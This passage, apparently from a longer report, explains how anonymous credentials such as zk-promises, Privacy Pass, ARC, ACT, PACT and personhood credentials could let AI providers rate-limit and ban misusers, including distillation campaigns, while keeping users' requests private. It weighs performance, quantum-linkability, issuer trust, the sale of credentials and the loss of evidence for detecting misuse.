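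In *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), each user keeps their own record instead. At every visit, the user gives the service a callback, which the service can use once to change that record later, either to ban the user or to lower their reputation score. The user's software has to collect any changes before it can prove that the record is in good standing.

Checking a visit takes the server less than 4 milliseconds, and the user's device less than a second in realistic conditions. Users can prove that their score is above a threshold without revealing the score, and the service can give higher usage limits to users with better scores.

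If users have to collect changes only once every 24 hours, a banned person could have most of a day before the ban takes effect, which would be enough time for hundreds of automated tries. An AI provider would therefore need a shorter interval, a strict rate limit or both.

### Tokens that limit how often someone can ask

Privacy Pass is a standard for anonymous tokens that each pay for one request. One common version uses a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it:

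1. The user's software picks a random number *m* and disguises it as *m* × *r*ᵉ, where *r* is another random number and *e* is public.
2. The issuer checks that the user is within their allowance, such as 100 tokens an hour, and signs the disguised number by raising it to a secret power *d*. The result is *m*ᵈ × *r*.
3. The software divides by *r*, leaving *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.
4. The user later sends *m* and the signature to a service, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has already used *m*.

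An AI provider could sell 1,000 tokens to a customer whose card details it has and later answer 1,000 requests without knowing which customer sent them.

The provider can't cancel tokens it has already issued to a particular user. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that a service can refuse an offending request, but the user can keep making requests with the remaining tokens. The article compares Privacy Pass with two newer designs. Anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) let a user make a fixed number of unlinkable requests from one credential. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden balance that the service can change.

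The next table shows the cost of 1,000 requests, calculated from Cloudflare's measurements. VOPRF is a version of Privacy Pass in which only someone with the issuer's secret key can check tokens.

| Method | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data exchanged | Can the service cut someone off early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass, blind signatures | 2.7 seconds | 0.04 seconds | About 810 KB | No |
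| Privacy Pass, VOPRF | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 seconds | About 160 KB | No |
| ARC | 0.001 seconds | 0.7 seconds | About 290 KB | No |
| ACT | 0.0003 seconds | 1.8 seconds | About 2 MB | Yes |

Even the slowest of these adds only about three milliseconds of server time per request, far less than a large model takes to write an answer.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) are the best fit for blocking repeat misuse. A provider could give each user 100 credits and deduct one for an ordinary prompt and 20 for a flagged one, without ever seeing anyone's balance. The provider issues an updated credential after each request, and it can ban a user by withholding that credential.

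The weakness of this scheme is that the service has to decide whether to penalise a user while they are still connected. Cloudflare acknowledges that blocking someone over a single request is risky. Tsang and colleagues similarly considered a 1997 design impractical for misbehaviour that a service discovers after the user has left. If an AI provider's reviewers find a problem the next morning, the user already has the updated credential. BLAC and zk-promises both let a service penalise the user later.

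### Why the 2025 proposal stalled

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, took up Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) in October 2025. IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025) records that its Privacy Pass group adopted the draft on condition that cryptographers review it before final approval. The group abandoned ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the public record of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the group couldn't develop an attractive version that would prevent quantum computers from being used to link requests.

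*Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains how a quantum computer could be used to link a user's old ARC requests. Each request includes a tag based on the sum of a fixed secret and a small number that differs between requests. Someone who had stored the tags could use a quantum computer to recover these sums years later. If the credential allows 1,000 requests, two tags with sums of 5,000,017 and 5,000,340 could come from the same user. Real secrets are so much larger that a match this close would almost never be a coincidence.

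BLAC's tickets have a similar weakness, since a quantum computer could recover *x* from any of them. This is a serious concern because AI prompts may still be sensitive in ten years. With ordinary Privacy Pass tokens and ACT, a quantum attacker could forge new credentials but couldn't link old requests. Patton describes a possible fix for ARC, but its computation grows in proportion to the number of requests allowed, so it wouldn't suit high limits.

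Privacy Pass is widely used. Mozilla (2026) lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers, as one deployment of Privacy Pass. The search company Kagi also uses Privacy Pass for private searches. These systems work partly because a few organisations agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

In June 2026, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced a more open system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), as The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports. In Mozilla's description, a site that already knows a user, such as a subscription service, gives their browser an endorsement. The browser exchanges the endorsement at another site for a credential with a hidden balance like ACT's. The second site learns that a site it trusts has endorsed the user, but not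 which site.

A VPN company could endorse each of its customers this way, so that websites could limit them individually instead of blocking an address they all share. The forum thread *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass* quotes the proposal, which mentions private AI searches as a use. But PACT is still a sketch, and Mozilla says the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

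### One identity per person at each service

All these limits fail if a banned person can get another credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that show their holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and services can't match these pseudonyms even if they compare records.

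A simple way to make such a pseudonym is to hash a secret number together with the service's name. Maria would always get the same pseudonym at one chatbot, so a ban there would continue to apply to her, but her pseudonym at another chatbot would be unrelated.

With personhood credentials, a requester who is cut off after five tries couldn't get more by opening another account. But Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part online. If a provider accepted three issuers, someone who enrolled with all of them would get 15 tries, which would raise the chance of success in the earlier example from about 5% to 14%. This is still far better for the provider than accounts that cost 26 cents each.

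World ID, which launched a year before the paper, is a large existing system of this kind. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't already enrolled. Adler and colleagues stress that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics.

More recent work applies a similar limit to software. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which an organisation vets a bot's operator and issues an ordinary signed statement. The bot then proves to a website that it has one, without revealing which. The proof includes a label derived from the website's name and the current period, so the bot can't use the same statement to get a second allowance until the next period. In the April draft, the website then issues an ARC credential for everyday requests, so the IETF group's decision to drop ARC is a setback. Rescorla and Barnes published a revised draft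 in July.

### Who issues the credential

A government could issue personhood credentials using its existing identity records, but it could refuse them to dissidents. A company could also issue them, but an issuer that secretly created extra credentials could supply an account farm. AI providers could issue the credentials themselves, since BLAC and similar designs prevent the issuer from recognising its own credentials later. Users would still have to hand over a document to enrol, and it could leak.

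Anonymity also depends on how many people have similar credentials. If only 12 people hold a credential from a certain issuer, revealing the issuer narrows the user down to one of those 12. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a dishonest website that issues its own credentials could give every user a different key, which would identify each of them. They suggest public checks that everyone receives the same key.

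People without documents could be shut out completely. To prevent this, Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers that check people in different ways. Mozilla proposes letting anyone without an endorsement fall back on today's methods, such as a CAPTCHA or an ordinary account. But misusers will also use the fallback if it gives the same access, and limiting its access would give people without documents a worse service.

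Under PACT, everyone also starts with the same access, because a higher limit for people with stronger endorsements would reveal who had endorsed them. Mozilla says this means setting the initial limit to suit the weakest endorsement. People can earn more access through good behaviour, so someone with few documents wouldn't necessarily stay at that limit.

Lost credentials cause a similar conflict. A banned person could pretend to have lost theirs and ask for a new one, but honest people also lose credentials, for example when they lose a phone. Tsang and colleagues suggest issuing a temporary credential that lets the service link the person's uses to each other, then restoring full anonymity after a waiting period that grows with each claim. An honest person would keep their access but lose some privacy during the wait.

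### Selling and lending credentials

Cryptography can show that a credential is valid, but not that its owner is using it. A person with no interest in AI could sell theirs for $50. At that price, the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns against Claude would have cost $1.2 million, or about 7.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. A large laboratory could afford this, although finding 24,000 willing sellers would be harder than registering 24,000 email addresses. Each ban would also use up a real person's credential instead of one that an account farm could replace for a few cents.

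Rate limits alone wouldn't have stopped those campaigns. With a limit of 100 requests a day each, 24,000 credentials could have produced 16 million exchanges in about a week.

One proposed response to the sale of personhood credentials is to make them expire, so that holders have to prove their identity again. A buyer would then need the seller's continued cooperation. Yearly checks would do little against a week-long misuse campaign, but checking every week would inconvenience legitimate users.

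Locking the credential inside a phone or security key makes it much harder to copy, but Mozilla objects to relying on this across the web because it gives device manufacturers control over who gets access. That objection is a good reason not to require such hardware for an ordinary chatbot, but it is weaker for a restricted cybersecurity model, where OpenAI already requires a hardware key.

### Studying requests that nobody can link

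If requests are fully unlinkable, a provider can still read each prompt and count similar ones. It would notice 50,000 copies of the "expert data analyst" prompt that Anthropic associated with distillation, and could charge extra credits for using that prompt. But it couldn't tell whether 20 people or 20,000 had sent the copies. It would also lose much of the evidence that Anthropic used to connect accounts, such as shared payment methods.

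Misuse split into innocent-looking requests would be even harder to find. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity makes patterns of misuse harder to detect and that their system doesn't support blocklists or audits of a particular bot's behaviour. They say this is intentional, to prevent websites from discriminating against individual bots, and that websites can still use other signals such as IP addresses. This is reasonable for limiting web traffic, but it leaves an AI provider without some of its most useful evidence.

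Personhood credentials avoid this problem because each person keeps the same pseudonym within a given service. The provider could score users, review their past prompts and ban them as it does now, without knowing their names. But it could also link all of a user's prompts to each other, so one that includes a CV or a home address could identify the author of the rest. Any chatbot that stores a user's conversations on its servers under one account already links them in much the same way.

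As a possible compromise, a provider could in principle use zk-promises callbacks to keep a Magnet-style inventory of attack components on the user's own device. At each visit, the user could prove that the total was below the limit, and the provider would learn only whether they had passed. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and innocent people's inventories would still fill up.

The provider would also have to choose the components in advance. If investigators discovered a new kind of attack in December, they could search November's prompts for pieces of it, but they couldn't find out which pieces had gone to the same person.
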